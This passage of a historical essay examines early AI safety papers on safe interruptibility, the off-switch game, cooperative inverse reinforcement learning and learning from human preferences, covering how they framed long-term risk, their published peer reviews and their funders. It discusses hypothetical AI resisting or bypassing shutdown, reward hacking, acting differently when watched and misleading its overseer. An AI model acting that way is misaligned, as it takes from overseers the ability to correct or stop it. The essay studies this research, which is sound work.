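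That can't be the whole explanation, because Everitt and colleagues named the risk openly, three of the five worked at DeepMind, and their example of a robot in a shower is as easy to picture as an off switch. But their main result was that agents fail without extra assumptions, and they described their general quantilising agent as unsuitable for practical use. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" likewise described its solution as purely theoretical. Christiano and colleagues gave other researchers a procedure they could run on their own models, and within two years OpenAI was using it on text.

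The cooperative game and the off-switch game weren't practical either, but they offered a short claim about how a machine would behave that people outside the field could understand and dispute. Carey, Yudkowsky, Neth and others disputed it for years, and every objection brought the original papers new readers. A bound on the number of mistakes is less likely to start an argument. *Inverse Reward Design* had a similar kind of claim and a memorable picture, but it came from the same group a year after the cooperative game, and many readers may have taken it for a sequel.

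## How the papers presented their purpose

Unlike most of the less-known papers, the four headline papers each have at least a sentence about long-term risk in the introduction, and three of them cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But only the off-switch paper starts by discussing machines that might outthink people. The other three spend a few sentences on long-term risk and far more on everyday examples.

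### Four introductions

Orseau and Armstrong started from a problem familiar to reinforcement learning researchers, that reward functions are hard to write. Their first example is a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and their second is the warehouse robot. They mentioned superintelligence only in two sentences near the end of the introduction. They wrote that "some people" worry that a "superintelligent" agent (the quotation marks are theirs) may resist shutdown, and offered their theorem about an idealised agent as a counterexample. Their conclusion is about robots that misbehave or get into a delicate situation.

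"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, opens with Wiener's warning and King Midas, so its subject from the first line is a powerful machine with the wrong objective. It mentions the long term explicitly in only one sentence, which pairs "long-term implications" for AI's relationship to humanity with short-term usefulness. The next sentence is about self-driving cars and personal assistants. The paper also connects the problem to a much older one in management, citing Steven Kerr's 1975 article about organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Its example about paperclips and staples is probably a reference to Bostrom's paperclip machine, but the paper doesn't explain it, so a reviewer who hadn't read Bostrom's book would have missed it.

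Christiano and colleagues began with the recent successes of reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear reward, and asked how to extend them to tasks like cleaning a table. Three sentences in the preprint mention long-term safety concerns. In two sentences in the introduction, they connected the difficulty of writing rewards to "recent concerns about misalignment" and called communicating people's real objectives a significant step towards addressing those concerns. In one sentence in the conclusion, they looked forward to "powerful RL systems" that serve complex human values. They did not describe in these sentences what might happen if the concerns were justified.

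The off-switch paper is much more direct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing asked what would become of people if machines thought more intelligently than they do. Turing thought this would be humbling even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The group cited a press article about the opinions of Facebook's AI expert for the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown, and pointed readers to a 2015 debate on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. They suggested that switching off an advanced system might be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go. In a parenthesis, they asked readers to imagine the extreme case in which the human in the paper's game is all of humanity and the robot is every AI system combined. Despite this directness, the paper is the only headline paper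 that doesn't cite Bostrom.

The counts in the table exclude the abstracts. They are approximate because it isn't always clear whether a sentence about a wrong objective is also about the long term.

| Paper | Sentences on long-term risk | Cited for it | Everyday examples | Established formalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong, UAI 2016 | 2 | Omohundro, Bostrom | Warehouse robot, robot at the edge of a cliff | MDPs, Q-learning and Sarsa |
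| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, NIPS 2016 | 1, plus 3 on Wiener's warning | Bostrom, Wiener | Self-driving cars, personal assistants, making coffee | Cooperative games, POMDPs and IRL |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, IJCAI 2017 | About 10 | Turing, Omohundro, Russell | Driverless car with a toddler on board | Game theory and the value of information |
| Christiano and colleagues, NIPS 2017 (preprint text) | 3 | Bostrom, Russell, Amodei and colleagues | Cleaning a table, scrambling an egg | Deep RL and the Bradley–Terry model |

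### From ethics workshops to main tracks

Both papers about shutdown have a history in workshops. Orseau and Armstrong credited two papers from the First International Workshop on AI and Ethics, held at the 2015 AAAI conference: Armstrong's on utility indifference, which dealt with a single interruption, and *Corrigibility* by Soares and colleagues. Orseau and Armstrong also cited, in a footnote, a post on an online forum about agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents.

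Orseau and Armstrong changed a good deal for the main track in "Safely Interruptible Agents". The paper covers repeated interruptions and uses convergence lemmas from the 1990s to prove results about Q-learning and Sarsa, two algorithms that any reviewer in the area would have known. It also compares its interruption scheme to the *options* framework, an existing way of letting an agent follow a different policy for a while. A reviewer could therefore see the paper as an extension of familiar work. The most speculative material, on an agent that no computer could run, comes last.

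The Berkeley group posted a preprint of "The Off-Switch Game" in November 2016. According to the workshop record, the paper appeared at an AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society on 4 February 2017, and it was in IJCAI's main track by August. The conference's page lists three keywords for it, all from the field of multi-agent systems: agent theories and models, coordination and cooperation, and cooperative games. These describe the paper's mathematics accurately but don't indicate that it is about controlling superhuman machines, as authors usually pick keywords from a conference's list, partly so that organisers can find suitable reviewers.

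The other two headline papers don't seem to have come by this route, as neither cites a paper from an AI ethics workshop. Christiano, Jan Leike and their colleagues did cite a workshop paper that Leike had co-written, but it came from a NIPS workshop on interactive machine learning.

### Two versions of the off-switch paper

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley did not tone down the risk in "The Off-Switch Game" for IJCAI's reviewers. The November 2016 preprint and the published paper both contain the Turing opening, the comparison with AlphaGo and the parenthesis about the human race. The workshop version came between the two, so it probably had all three as well.

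The preprint of "The Off-Switch Game" concluded that agents with uncertainty about their utility function "will accept or seek out" human oversight. The revised version says only that such agents "have incentives" to do so. It also calls the approach promising for the design of "safe and effective AI systems", where the preprint had "safe AI systems". It omits the preprint's remark that a completely uncertain robot offers the largest margin of safety, which was there only to add that such a robot would be useless.

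Two of the cuts do concern long-term problems. The preprint mentions an earlier proposal by Daniel Dewey for agents that learn an uncertain utility function, which he argued would avoid wireheading. It also leaves for future work the question of whether the robot has an incentive to manipulate the person who supplies its information. The group expected their model to give the robot no reason to mislead her. The revised version replaces that expectation with the caveat that a robot might have other sources of information. The two versions don't show why the group made these changes. Some may have saved space, but overall they narrowed the claims and admitted more limits, as a careful reviewer would ask.

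### Did they play the risk down?

The best evidence that the papers left out some of their motivations to get through peer review comes from Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016). In an interview on Filan's podcast about research into existential risk from AI (Filan 2021), he said that the paper's cooperative game makes it possible to study the limits on how well people can communicate their goals to a machine. Filan replied that he hadn't found those limits in the paper. Hadfield-Menell said they were probably among the motivations that were "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

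So at least one of the researchers thought that reviewers restricted what he could write. He was talking about people's cognitive limits, which limit how much they can tell a system about what they want. He did not say that reviewers would have rejected any mention of existential risk, and the published paper does cite Bostrom. But shortly before, he had said that the people who write down goals for increasingly advanced systems are themselves the human player in the game, and that this matters for existential risk.

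The same interview suggests that the mixture of long-term and everyday concerns was sincere. When Filan asked how assistance games could reduce existential risk, Hadfield-Menell described this as an extension of their benefits for present systems. He said that a researcher in a laboratory can break some hardware and try again, whereas a system in the real world often has to get the details right the first time. He also said that building present-day systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because current methods can't keep track of uncertainty about objectives well enough. He saw the games mainly as a tool for analysis that could show where research was needed. He said this in 2021, but if he already held these views in 2016, a paper that promised more would have overstated what he believed.

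The phrase "some people" in the UAI paper is harder to defend, because Armstrong had been writing about AIs that resist shutdown since 2010 and was one of those people. A reader who didn't know his work could easily take the theorem for a sceptic's answer to Omohundro and Bostrom. Orseau and Armstrong's wording distanced them from the worry, but they didn't hide where the work came from. The title page gives Armstrong's affiliations as the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, and the reference list includes *Superintelligence*.

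The off-switch paper is the best test of the idea that researchers had to play the risk down. The same four people wrote it and the cooperative-game paper, and it passed review at a general conference with Turing's superhuman machines in its opening paragraph. Hadfield-Menell also seems to have described the work in much the same way to people who already cared about safety. His slides on MIRI's website, titled *The Off Switch*, present the paper's argument in plainer words. In them, he gave his goal as incentive schemes with provable guarantees that people can shut a system down. He separated "ordinary" engineering challenges, such as the expense of turning a system off, from "extraordinary" ones, which apparently meant an agent that acts to prevent its shutdown.

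One acceptance shows that a bold opening didn't always lead to rejection, but not how often reviewers objected to such openings, since rejected papers rarely leave a public record. The difference between the four papers probably has more to do with their subjects. Engineers could already face a learner that picked up a bias from interruptions, or a task whose reward function nobody could write. A robot that disabled its switch to finish a task was still mostly hypothetical in 2017, so there was little reason to study one except the long-term worry.

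### What the translation cost

All four papers truthfully state their long-term motive. They replace a worry that nobody could test with a narrower problem that has a checkable answer. The UAI paper turns the claim that an AI will resist shutdown into a question about whether a learner's estimates converge to the right values despite interruptions. "The Off-Switch Game" turns it into a question about whether one number, $\Delta$, is positive. Reviewers could check either answer without believing in superintelligence, and critics could find the exact assumption they rejected. However, each model leaves out part of the original worry.

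In the interruption framework, $I$ and $\theta$ describe how the agent responds once somebody has pressed the button, but nothing in the model represents who pressed it, why, or whether they were right to. Orseau and Armstrong could leave this out because they assumed a correct reward function.

The cooperative game includes the person and her reasons, but it leaves out most of what made Wiener's machine frightening. He was writing about a machine whose operation people can't effectively interfere with. The game's definition doesn't make the robot stronger or cleverer than the person. The closest thing to a difference in power is in the office-supplies example, where the robot makes at least 90 items and she makes two. That only gives her a better reason to teach it well. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said the real version of the game would contain several people, rewards that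 change over time, and a great deal that the players can't observe.

The off-switch game gives the robot power, because it can always bypass the person without penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the game as an abstract model, like the prisoner's dilemma, of situations that might involve many people and machines, deception or physical coercion, though the game itself includes none of these. Wängberg and colleagues complained that even the game theory was incomplete, because the original analysis treats the human as an irrational player.

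Christiano and colleagues' paper had the least theory and the most measurable results. Their agent doesn't reason about the people who judge it, so the experiments couldn't show whether a more capable system would resist those people. The measurements also came from tasks with a known reward, whereas the long-term worry is about goals that nobody can write down. They could judge the agent's backflip only by watching the videos.

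## What the published NIPS reviews said

NIPS published anonymous reviews of the papers it accepted, including those on the cooperative game and on learning from human preferences. It had done the same for 2013 and 2014, when it also posted the authors' replies, according to the blog post *Make the Best Peer Reviews Public* (2015). The 2016 and 2017 pages have no replies, but the reviews are still the most direct evidence of what reviewers considered.

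*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2018) describes how the conference chose 568 papers from about 2,400. Most papers went to six reviewers, who scored technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity from 1 to 5 and explained their scores in writing. They also rated their confidence as 3 if they were experts, 2 if they had understood the whole paper reasonably well, and 1 if they might have missed significant parts. A pair of senior reviewers, called area chairs, decided on each paper. The program chairs set no cut-off score, and according to *The review process for NIPS 2016* (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, 2016), the written comments, the authors' reply and the discussion played an important role. The public pages for 2016 show the comments and confidence ratings but not the scores.

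Reviewers weren't told who had written a paper. NeurIPS's *Author Guidelines* (2017) instructed authors to leave out names, affiliations and acknowledgements, so the reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* couldn't see the acknowledgements that hint at its long-term aims. The anonymity was imperfect because authors could post preprints, which they did for 43% of that year's submissions, according to NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017).

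### A new model with unremarkable theorems

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" had four reviewers, who each rated their confidence 2. Reviewer 1 called the model novel and potentially useful, Reviewer 2 liked the "general unifying framework", and Reviewer 3 thought the model might have practical impact. Reviewer 4 found the problem interesting but called the contribution "doubtful" in quality and novelty.

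None of the reviewers was impressed by the mathematics. Reviewer 2 found the theoretical results "quite straightforward" and some of the proofs hand-wavy, and Reviewer 3 didn't think the theory was particularly deep. Reviewer 1 wanted an experiment with real data, because a simulated person had done all the teaching in the paper.

Reviewer 4 made the most serious complaint, that the proof of Theorem 1, which reduces the game to a single coordinator's problem, was "either wrong or not clear enough". In the proof, the robot can work out what the coordinator would do. Reviewer 4 saw a contradiction because the coordinator's choices include a rule for the person, which presumably isn't the robot's to choose. But the robot only has to know that rule, not carry it out, and it can calculate the rule because it sees everything the coordinator sees. The proof was probably correct but too terse, and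 Malik and colleagues later built their faster method on the same reduction.

Two reviewers who rated their confidence at 2 misread parts of the paper. Reviewer 1 called the office-supplies game a "coffee supplier" example. Reviewer 4 doubted that the assumption of expert demonstrations would hold in practice, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were arguing against that assumption.

Some of the reviewers' technical questions came up again in later debates. Reviewer 2 found it strange that both players know the probability distribution from which the person's preferences are drawn, and suggested treating it as the robot's prior belief. Where that prior should come from became one of the main objections to the approach. Reviewer 3 wanted more about what happens when several pairs of policies are equally good, a coordination problem that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues took up ten years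 later.

Reviewer 3 came closest of the four to addressing the safety motive, remarking that the King Midas analogy "could be elaborated on" because not all readers might know it. The same reviewer asked for more discussion of why the game was interesting and which real situations it represented. The paper opens with Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose, but this evidently hadn't answered the reviewer's question, and no reviewer mentioned the warning.

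One of the 2014 program chairs wrote in a diary entry, *Thursday 28th August* (2014), that new directions tend to divide reviewers because not everyone is comfortable with the unfamiliar. If an area chair felt that a paper was taking the field somewhere new, the chairs might overlook weaknesses in its evaluation or derivations. The cooperative game paper also took a new direction, which may explain why it was accepted despite its mixed reviews, though nothing public shows that its area chairs reasoned this way in 2016.

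### An important problem and an incremental method

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al.) had three reviewers, and only Reviewer 1 was enthusiastic. This reviewer recommended acceptance because "it is an important problem", the approach was interesting and the experiments were well conducted. The reviewer also correctly predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention. But the review summarized the problem as reinforcement learning "in scenarios in which the reward function is unclear", which someone could consider important without worrying about superintelligence.

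Reviewer 2 wrote three unfavourable sentences and called the method a "trivially" easy extension of existing ones. Reviewer 3 found the paper clear and sound but "rather incremental", and hesitated to accept work whose main novelty was using neural networks and harder tasks.

Reviewer 3 was also suspicious of the finding that, on the robot tasks, agents trained on synthetic labels sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward, although the labels contain less information. Reviewer 1 suggested that people might judge a clip by how promising the situation looks and so reward progress early. That might explain some results with human labels, but not this one, because the synthetic labels came from a program that only added up the true reward in each clip. Christiano and colleagues attributed the result to a smoother learned reward, but Reviewer 3 found this explanation unsatisfying.

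None of the three mentioned misalignment or long-term risk.

### Where reviewers noticed safety

*Inverse Reward Design* received the most favorable reviews of the safety papers, and its reviewers came closest to describing its purpose. Reviewer 1 wrote that it offered "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem", and was the only reviewer of any of these papers to use that term. Reviewer 2 described it as a way to reduce unintended consequences. Reviewer 3 complained that it lacked a clear definition of reward hacking, and suggested illustrating the idea with a racing agent that cuts corners or drives over people.

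Reviewer 2 nevertheless suspected "substantial confusion" in the central idea. The formula for how likely a designer is to write the reward $\tilde w$ when she intends $w^{*}$ includes a constant that makes the probabilities of all the rewards she could have written add up to 1. The robot can't ignore this constant because it changes with $w^{*}$, and calculating it means summing over all possible *written* rewards. Reviewer 2 mistook it for the constant in Bayes' rule, which sums over all possible *intended* rewards. After the authors' reply, the reviewer understood the section much better and changed the score. Like Reviewer 2 of the cooperative game paper, this reviewer asked where the prior should come from.

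The conference chose *Inverse Reward Design* for one of 40 oral presentations, from 3,240 submissions. The area chairs' reasons aren't public, but a reviewer's open use of alignment language didn't prevent the selection.

Amin and colleagues, who had connected their work to AI safety in the introduction, received the only comment that criticises anything like a long-term framing. Reviewer 1 found the introduction's examples good motivation but too broad, and "a little too 'strong AI' to be helpful", because they didn't help a reader see how the algorithms would work. *Strong AI* is an old name for machines with general, human-like intelligence. The reviewer called the theory valuable and asked for one concrete example that readers could follow throughout. Reviewer 2 mentioned safety in passing, as one of the things a person might care about in every task, along with norms and preferences.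 Reviewer 3 only wanted some experiments.

Reviewer 1 also asked whether a mistake should count if it happens in a state the agent hardly ever reaches. When a person corrects single actions, the agent may learn about such a mistake even though it barely affects its average reward. This may not matter much for a parking robot, but the question is more important for safety than the reviewer suggested, because a powerful system can do the most damage in a rare situation.

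All three reviewers of El Mhamdi and colleagues treated safe interruptibility as an established technical property, a year after Orseau and Armstrong had defined it. Reviewer 3 wrote that the earlier paper had "opened many avenues of research" and called the problem important. Two reviewers praised the self-driving car example, and none mentioned the "big red button" of the newspapers. The objections were technical. Reviewer 1 asked whether the new definition implied the old one, and noted that cars of different brands might not tell each other about interruptions. Reviewer 2 regretted that the analysis covered only agents that keep a table of values, not the neural networks that most applications need.

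Steinhardt and Liang's paper had six reviewers, two of whom gave their confidence as 1. Most of the reviewers questioned its independence assumption, which Steinhardt and Liang had called surprisingly weak. Reviewer 4 thought it rather strong, and Reviewer 5 compared it to an assumption that "almost never holds". None of the reviews mentioned safety. In January 2017, a month after the conference, Liang (2017) included the same result as a contribution to safety in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website.

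### A similar paper about teaching

*Showing versus doing* (2016), which the same conference accepted, is a useful comparison for the cooperative game. Both deal with how a person should act when a learner is watching, and both predict that a good teacher will depart from the best course of action. *Showing versus doing* tested people instead of simulating them. In one experiment, which seems to be the source of the coloured-tile data that Milli and Dragan reused, participants who had to teach took longer routes that showed which tiles were safe. Nothing in the paper's six reviews suggests a connection with AI risk.

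The reviews of *Showing versus doing* were much like those of the cooperative game. Reviewer 3 called its model a straightforward combination of two earlier ideas, and reviewers had also called the cooperative game's theorems straightforward. Three reviewers found mistakes in the printed algorithm, and one of them noted that the main loop could never start. The paper already had human data, which the cooperative game lacked, so reviewers who doubted its experiments asked for better statistics. The most favorable reviewer found the paper refreshing in a field full of "mathematical acrobatics".

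The reviews of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" look similar to these, which is weak evidence that a long-term motive neither strongly helped nor strongly hurt a paper. The comparison covers only two papers, and both were accepted.

The table covers all 28 reviews. The last column records any wording that connects a paper with AI safety, so it leaves out mentions of safe tiles.

| Paper | Reviewer | Praise | Complaint | Safety |
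|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative game | 1 | Novel, can be useful | No real data | None |
| | 2 | Unifying framework, useful insight | Straightforward theory, loose proofs | None |
| | 3 | Novel model, possible practical impact | Theory not deep, examples come late | Wants King Midas explained |
| | 4 | Interesting problem, well written | Doubtful novelty, Theorem 1 wrong or unclear | None |
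| Christiano and colleagues | 1 | Important problem, good experiments | Little theory, learned reward not compared with true one | None |
| | 2 | None | Trivial extension | None |
| | 3 | Interesting, clear, sound | Incremental, one result unexplained | None |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | 1 | Novel, elegant, important | Toy experiments | Value alignment |
| | 2 | Highly relevant, very interesting idea | Confused derivation, later clarified | Unintended consequences |
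| | 3 | Interesting, relevant to the real world | Unclear examples | Reward hacking |
| Amin and colleagues | 1 | Comprehensive, valuable theory | No concrete example | Examples too "strong AI" |
| | 2 | Sound, generally applicable results | Dense, practicality hard to judge | Safety as one human concern |
| | 3 | Novel, well written | No experiments | None |
| El Mhamdi and colleagues | 1 | Well motivated, novel ideas | Relation to 2016 definition unclear | Technical property only |
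| | 2 | Interesting extension | Very limited setting, no experiments | Technical property only |
| | 3 | Important problem, solid theory | Few tools for extending the work | Technical property only |
| Steinhardt and Liang | 1 | Elegant, enjoyable to read | Unsure how much rests on earlier theorems | None |
| | 2 | Unusual problem | Advance on earlier work unclear, later withdrawn | None |
| | 3 | Well written, no flaws in proofs | Assumption may be unrealistic | None |
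| | 4 | Novel use of existing tools | Assumptions need better motivation | None |
| | 5 | Important problem | Borderline, thin experiments | None |
| | 6 | Interesting, strong result | Assumption hard to verify | None |
| *Showing versus doing* | 1 | New approach, well written | Algorithms unclear | None |
| | 2 | Very interesting question | Loose comparison with human data | None |
| | 3 | Important, possible high impact | Vague predictions | None |
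| | 4 | Predicts behaviour fairly well | Algorithm can't run as printed | None |
| | 5 | Very interesting topic | Weak statistics in one experiment | None |
| | 6 | Novel and exciting | One equation unexplained | None |

Not counting *Showing versus doing*, six papers connected with safety received reviews from 22 reviewers. No reviewer mentioned superintelligence or the danger of losing control of a machine. They mostly asked for evidence and examples. Five of the six papers had a reviewer who wanted more experiments or more realistic ones, and reviewers of three asked for a better real-life example. Such requests give authors an ordinary reason to use cars and household robots as examples in their introductions, whatever they think reviewers believe about the distant future.

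### What the public record leaves out

NIPS published reviews only for papers it accepted, and it rejected more than 4,400 submissions across 2016 and 2017. If a reviewer rejected one of them for taking superintelligence seriously, the comment is not on the conference's website. The published reviews also don't settle whether Hadfield-Menell was right that some of his motivations would not have passed peer review, because reviewers could not object to motivations that had been left out of the submission.

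The reasoning behind the decisions is also not public. Under the 2017 guidelines, NIPS was to publish *meta-reviews*, in which an area chair sums up the case for or against a paper, but the proceedings page for Amin and colleagues' paper links only to the paper, its reviews and a supplement. The 2016 page for Steinhardt and Liang's paper has no meta-review either. One of their reviewers wrote that the paper was borderline and that the decision would depend on the authors' reply and the discussion, neither of which is public. Discussion didn't often change scores, though. Shah and colleagues found that only about one in ten of the reviews submitted before the 2016 replies changed afterwards.

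Chance also played a part in which papers were accepted. In 2014, NIPS had two separate committees review the same 170 papers, as *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) recounts. According to *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and each accepted only about half of the papers the other did. With four different reviewers, the cooperative game paper might have been rejected even if their views on AI risk had been the same.

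UAI and IJCAI don't seem to have published their 2016 and 2017 reviews, so there is no public record of how reviewers reacted to Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about a superintelligent agent, or to *The Off-Switch Game*, the only headline paper that opened with the idea of machines outthinking people.

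## Who wrote the papers and who paid for them

NIPS reviewers judged papers without seeing names, affiliations or acknowledgements. The published versions include all three, so readers can see who employed the researchers and which funders they thanked. Some of the money came from *safety funders*, who gave it because they worried about far more capable AI. The rest came from ordinary research funders, such as science agencies, the military and companies with other reasons to pay for AI research.

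| Paper | Institutions | Safety funders | Ordinary research funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safely interruptible agents* | Google DeepMind, Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI | Alexander Tamas, thanked without mention of a grant | None named |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative game | University of California, Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Life Institute | DARPA, Defense Sciences Office, Berkeley Deep Drive, NSF fellowship |
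| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI, International Computer Science Institute | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy Project, Future of Life Institute | Berkeley Deep Drive, NSF Career Award, NSF fellowship |
| Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain | None named | OpenAI and DeepMind themselves |
| Milli and colleagues | University of California, Berkeley | None named | None named |
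| Leike and colleagues | Australian National University, MIRI | None named | None named |
| Everitt and colleagues | Australian National University, DeepMind | None named | Australian Research Council |

These seven papers list 28 authors in total, but only 18 different people. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell each appear on three of the papers, and Orseau, Leike, Legg and Abbeel on two. Two more of the less-known papers name funders of AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute paid for Evans and colleagues' work on inconsistent preferences, and *Inverse Reward Design* thanks the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Open Philanthropy Project.

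### Oxford, DeepMind and Canberra

Armstrong held a post at Oxford and was also a research associate of MIRI, which announced the interruptibility paper as a new angle on corrigibility. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave his title as Alexander Tamas Fellow. Tamas, an investor, presumably paid for the post, which would explain why the paper thanks him.

In the same announcement, Armstrong said he looked forward to more work with DeepMind, and Orseau called the collaboration one of the first steps towards AI safety research. The announcement also described practical engineering uses. People training a Mars rover on Earth may have to shut it down and carry it back whenever it strays, but it shouldn't learn to expect this help, because nobody can provide it on Mars. An automated delivery vehicle shouldn't learn to behave differently when somebody is watching.

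Orseau was already interested in long-term questions when he wrote the paper. MIRI's suggestions for further reading included an item on his views about artificial general intelligence and a paper he had written with Mark Ring about agents that are part of the world they act in. So he and his co-author had similar interests but different employers.

Three of the seven papers also share a theoretical background that developed with little safety funding. Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University in Canberra, had described AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could generate and plans optimally given its beliefs about them. Orseau and Armstrong rejected AIXI for their last theorem because it may never learn to act optimally, and instead used a related agent by Lattimore and Hutter. Leike, who was then at Hutter's university, and his colleagues included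 AIXI in their paper's keywords. Hutter co-wrote the paper on corrupted rewards, whose experiments ran in a software package called AIXIjs.

Researchers in this school had been proving theorems about agents of unlimited intelligence for years, and had published some at specialist conferences on learning theory. They therefore had practice at getting claims about extremely capable agents past technical reviewers, which most writers on long-term risk had not tried. MIRI benefited from this experience. On both 2016 UAI papers, MIRI affiliates wrote with someone who had already published on the theory of learning agents.

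### The Future of Life Institute's grants

The Future of Life Institute ran the first large grant programme for this kind of research. Elon Musk promised it \$10 million in January 2015, and that July it awarded about \$7 million to 37 projects. The grants averaged roughly \$190,000, enough to pay a student or junior researcher for a few years. Russell had helped write the research priorities that the institute published alongside its call for safety research, and "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" and "The Off-Switch Game" both thank the institute.

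It is hard to credit the programme with the earliest paper, because AAAI accepted the paper by Evans and colleagues in the autumn of 2015, only a few months after the institute announced the awards. The research was probably under way by the time of the announcement, although the grant may have helped to finish it. People who apply for money to work on inferring human values have also usually started thinking about how to do it.

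### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted Berkeley about \$5.6 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with Russell as its director. The grant was about thirty times the average Future of Life Institute award.

The cooperative-game paper names the center in its acknowledgements, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had posted a preprint in June 2016, two months before the grant. That preprint has no acknowledgements and already contains the definition of the game, the reduction to a POMDP and the paperclip example. The center's money could therefore have paid for revisions and later experiments, but not for the idea. The grant could have helped fund the off-switch paper, whose preprint appeared in November 2016, though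 three months is a short time to conceive and write a paper.

"The Off-Switch Game" thanks both the center and the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy had paid to set up the center, so the two may be a single source of money, and the table's count of three safety funders is probably too high.

The military funding appears to be older. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" lists as funders a DARPA programme called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery and, separately, a contract with the Defense Sciences Office. That office is part of DARPA, so the two entries may refer to a single award. The contract number contains 15, which stands for the fiscal year in US government contracts, so the award was probably made between October 2014 and September 2015. Judging by its name, the programme had nothing to do with controlling advanced AI. The later paper, "The Off-Switch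 Game", does not mention DARPA.

Both papers acknowledge support from Berkeley Deep Drive, a university centre that works with the car industry on automated driving. Both also mention self-driving cars, but this is weak evidence of the sponsor's influence, because cars were an obvious example for anyone writing about robots in 2016.

The NSF supported people more than projects. Its graduate fellowship paid Hadfield-Menell as a student, and its Career Award, which goes to early-career professors, presumably went to Dragan. Neither award implies that the NSF had considered the off-switch problem and found it important.

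These researchers could publish at the main conferences without safety funding. Russell had proposed IRL at a learning theory conference in 1998, Abbeel had published on learning from demonstrations at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2004, and Dragan had published on how a robot's movements can reveal its intentions. They built the cooperative game mostly from this earlier work. A grant to this group mainly let it work more on a problem that Russell already cared about.

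### Two companies and one experiment

The human-preferences paper has no outside funder. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. The conference version lists Tom Brown at Google Brain, though the preprint gives only a private e-mail address for him. Christiano and colleagues thank OpenAI and DeepMind for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration". The collaboration was notable because the two companies competed for the same researchers and worked on many of the same problems.

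*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) doesn't explain how the collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind began. It may have grown partly out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Christiano had co-written. One of that paper's five problems was how to learn from limited human oversight, and a year later both men were working on it at OpenAI. Leike had moved from Canberra to DeepMind. In 2016 he had also written a workshop paper with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier about an agent that loses some reward each time it chooses to observe its reward. This is close to the problem of an agent that must use a person's time to learn what she wants. The 2017 paper cites the workshop paper as a possible way to choose better questions.

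The acknowledgements thank Orseau, Krakovna and Evans, among others, for reading drafts. Orseau and Krakovna were then at DeepMind, finishing the paper on corrupted rewards. So the DeepMind–Oxford connection continued, and people from three of the other papers had seen this one before it was published, which suggests how small the circle was.

The experiments were cheap, so the main expense was the researchers' time, which their employers paid for. That makes it harder to tell safety funding from ordinary research funding. DeepMind belonged to Google, which had commercial reasons to want better reinforcement learning. OpenAI was then a non-profit that depended on donations, and some of its donors cared a great deal about long-term risk. A salary from either could have supported both safety and ordinary research, and the paper doesn't separate the two. OpenAI also appears in the table because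 Abbeel had a post there as well as at Berkeley by the time of the off-switch paper.

### Papers that name no safety funder

Four of the seven papers in the table name no safety funder, and the reasons seem to differ. Milli and colleagues thank only Daniel Filan, for comments on a draft. But Milli's coauthors Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell also wrote the off-switch paper, which appeared at the same conference that summer with a full list of funders. The omission was probably due to a page limit or an oversight rather than a separate source of money.

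"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" thanks Hutter and Everitt and names no grant. But Taylor and Fallenstein worked at MIRI, a non-profit funded by donations from people worried about advanced AI, so their salaries were AI safety funding even though the paper doesn't mention it.

Everitt and colleagues openly named the long-term danger in their paper on corrupted rewards, which was funded by a general science grant. Evans and colleagues had safety funding but didn't mention the danger. So a reader can't tell from a paper's funding how openly it discusses the risk, or tell from the discussion who funded it. The pattern also suggests that safety funders weren't paying for mentions of superintelligence.

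### What an acknowledgement can show

Researchers write "supported by" whether a grant paid for the whole project, one student's summer or a computer that the group also used for other work. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" lists six funding sources but doesn't specify what each one paid for. Losing any one of them might have made no difference, or Hadfield-Menell might have worked on something else.

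Funders prefer applicants who are likely to publish, so a list of successful grantees would look impressive even if the money had changed nothing. A fairer test would compare the Future of Life Institute's grantees with the applicants it nearly funded, by counting how many in each group published safety papers in main tracks over the next few years. Without that comparison, the evidence that safety money produced these papers is mostly their timing, which fits poorly for two of the earliest.

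More plausibly, the money helped keep people on the subject after their first papers. The center at Berkeley gave Russell's group five years of funding, long enough for students to write theses on value alignment, which a single award of \$190,000 would hardly have supported. That effect would show up in the papers of 2018 and later, and perhaps in who chose to apply to Berkeley.

The paper's ordinary funding from DARPA and the NSF is also weak evidence that long-term safety had become respectable by 2016. DARPA's programme was about scientific discovery, and the NSF fellowship went to a promising student whatever he chose to study, so neither agency had to approve of the warning from Wiener on the paper's first page.

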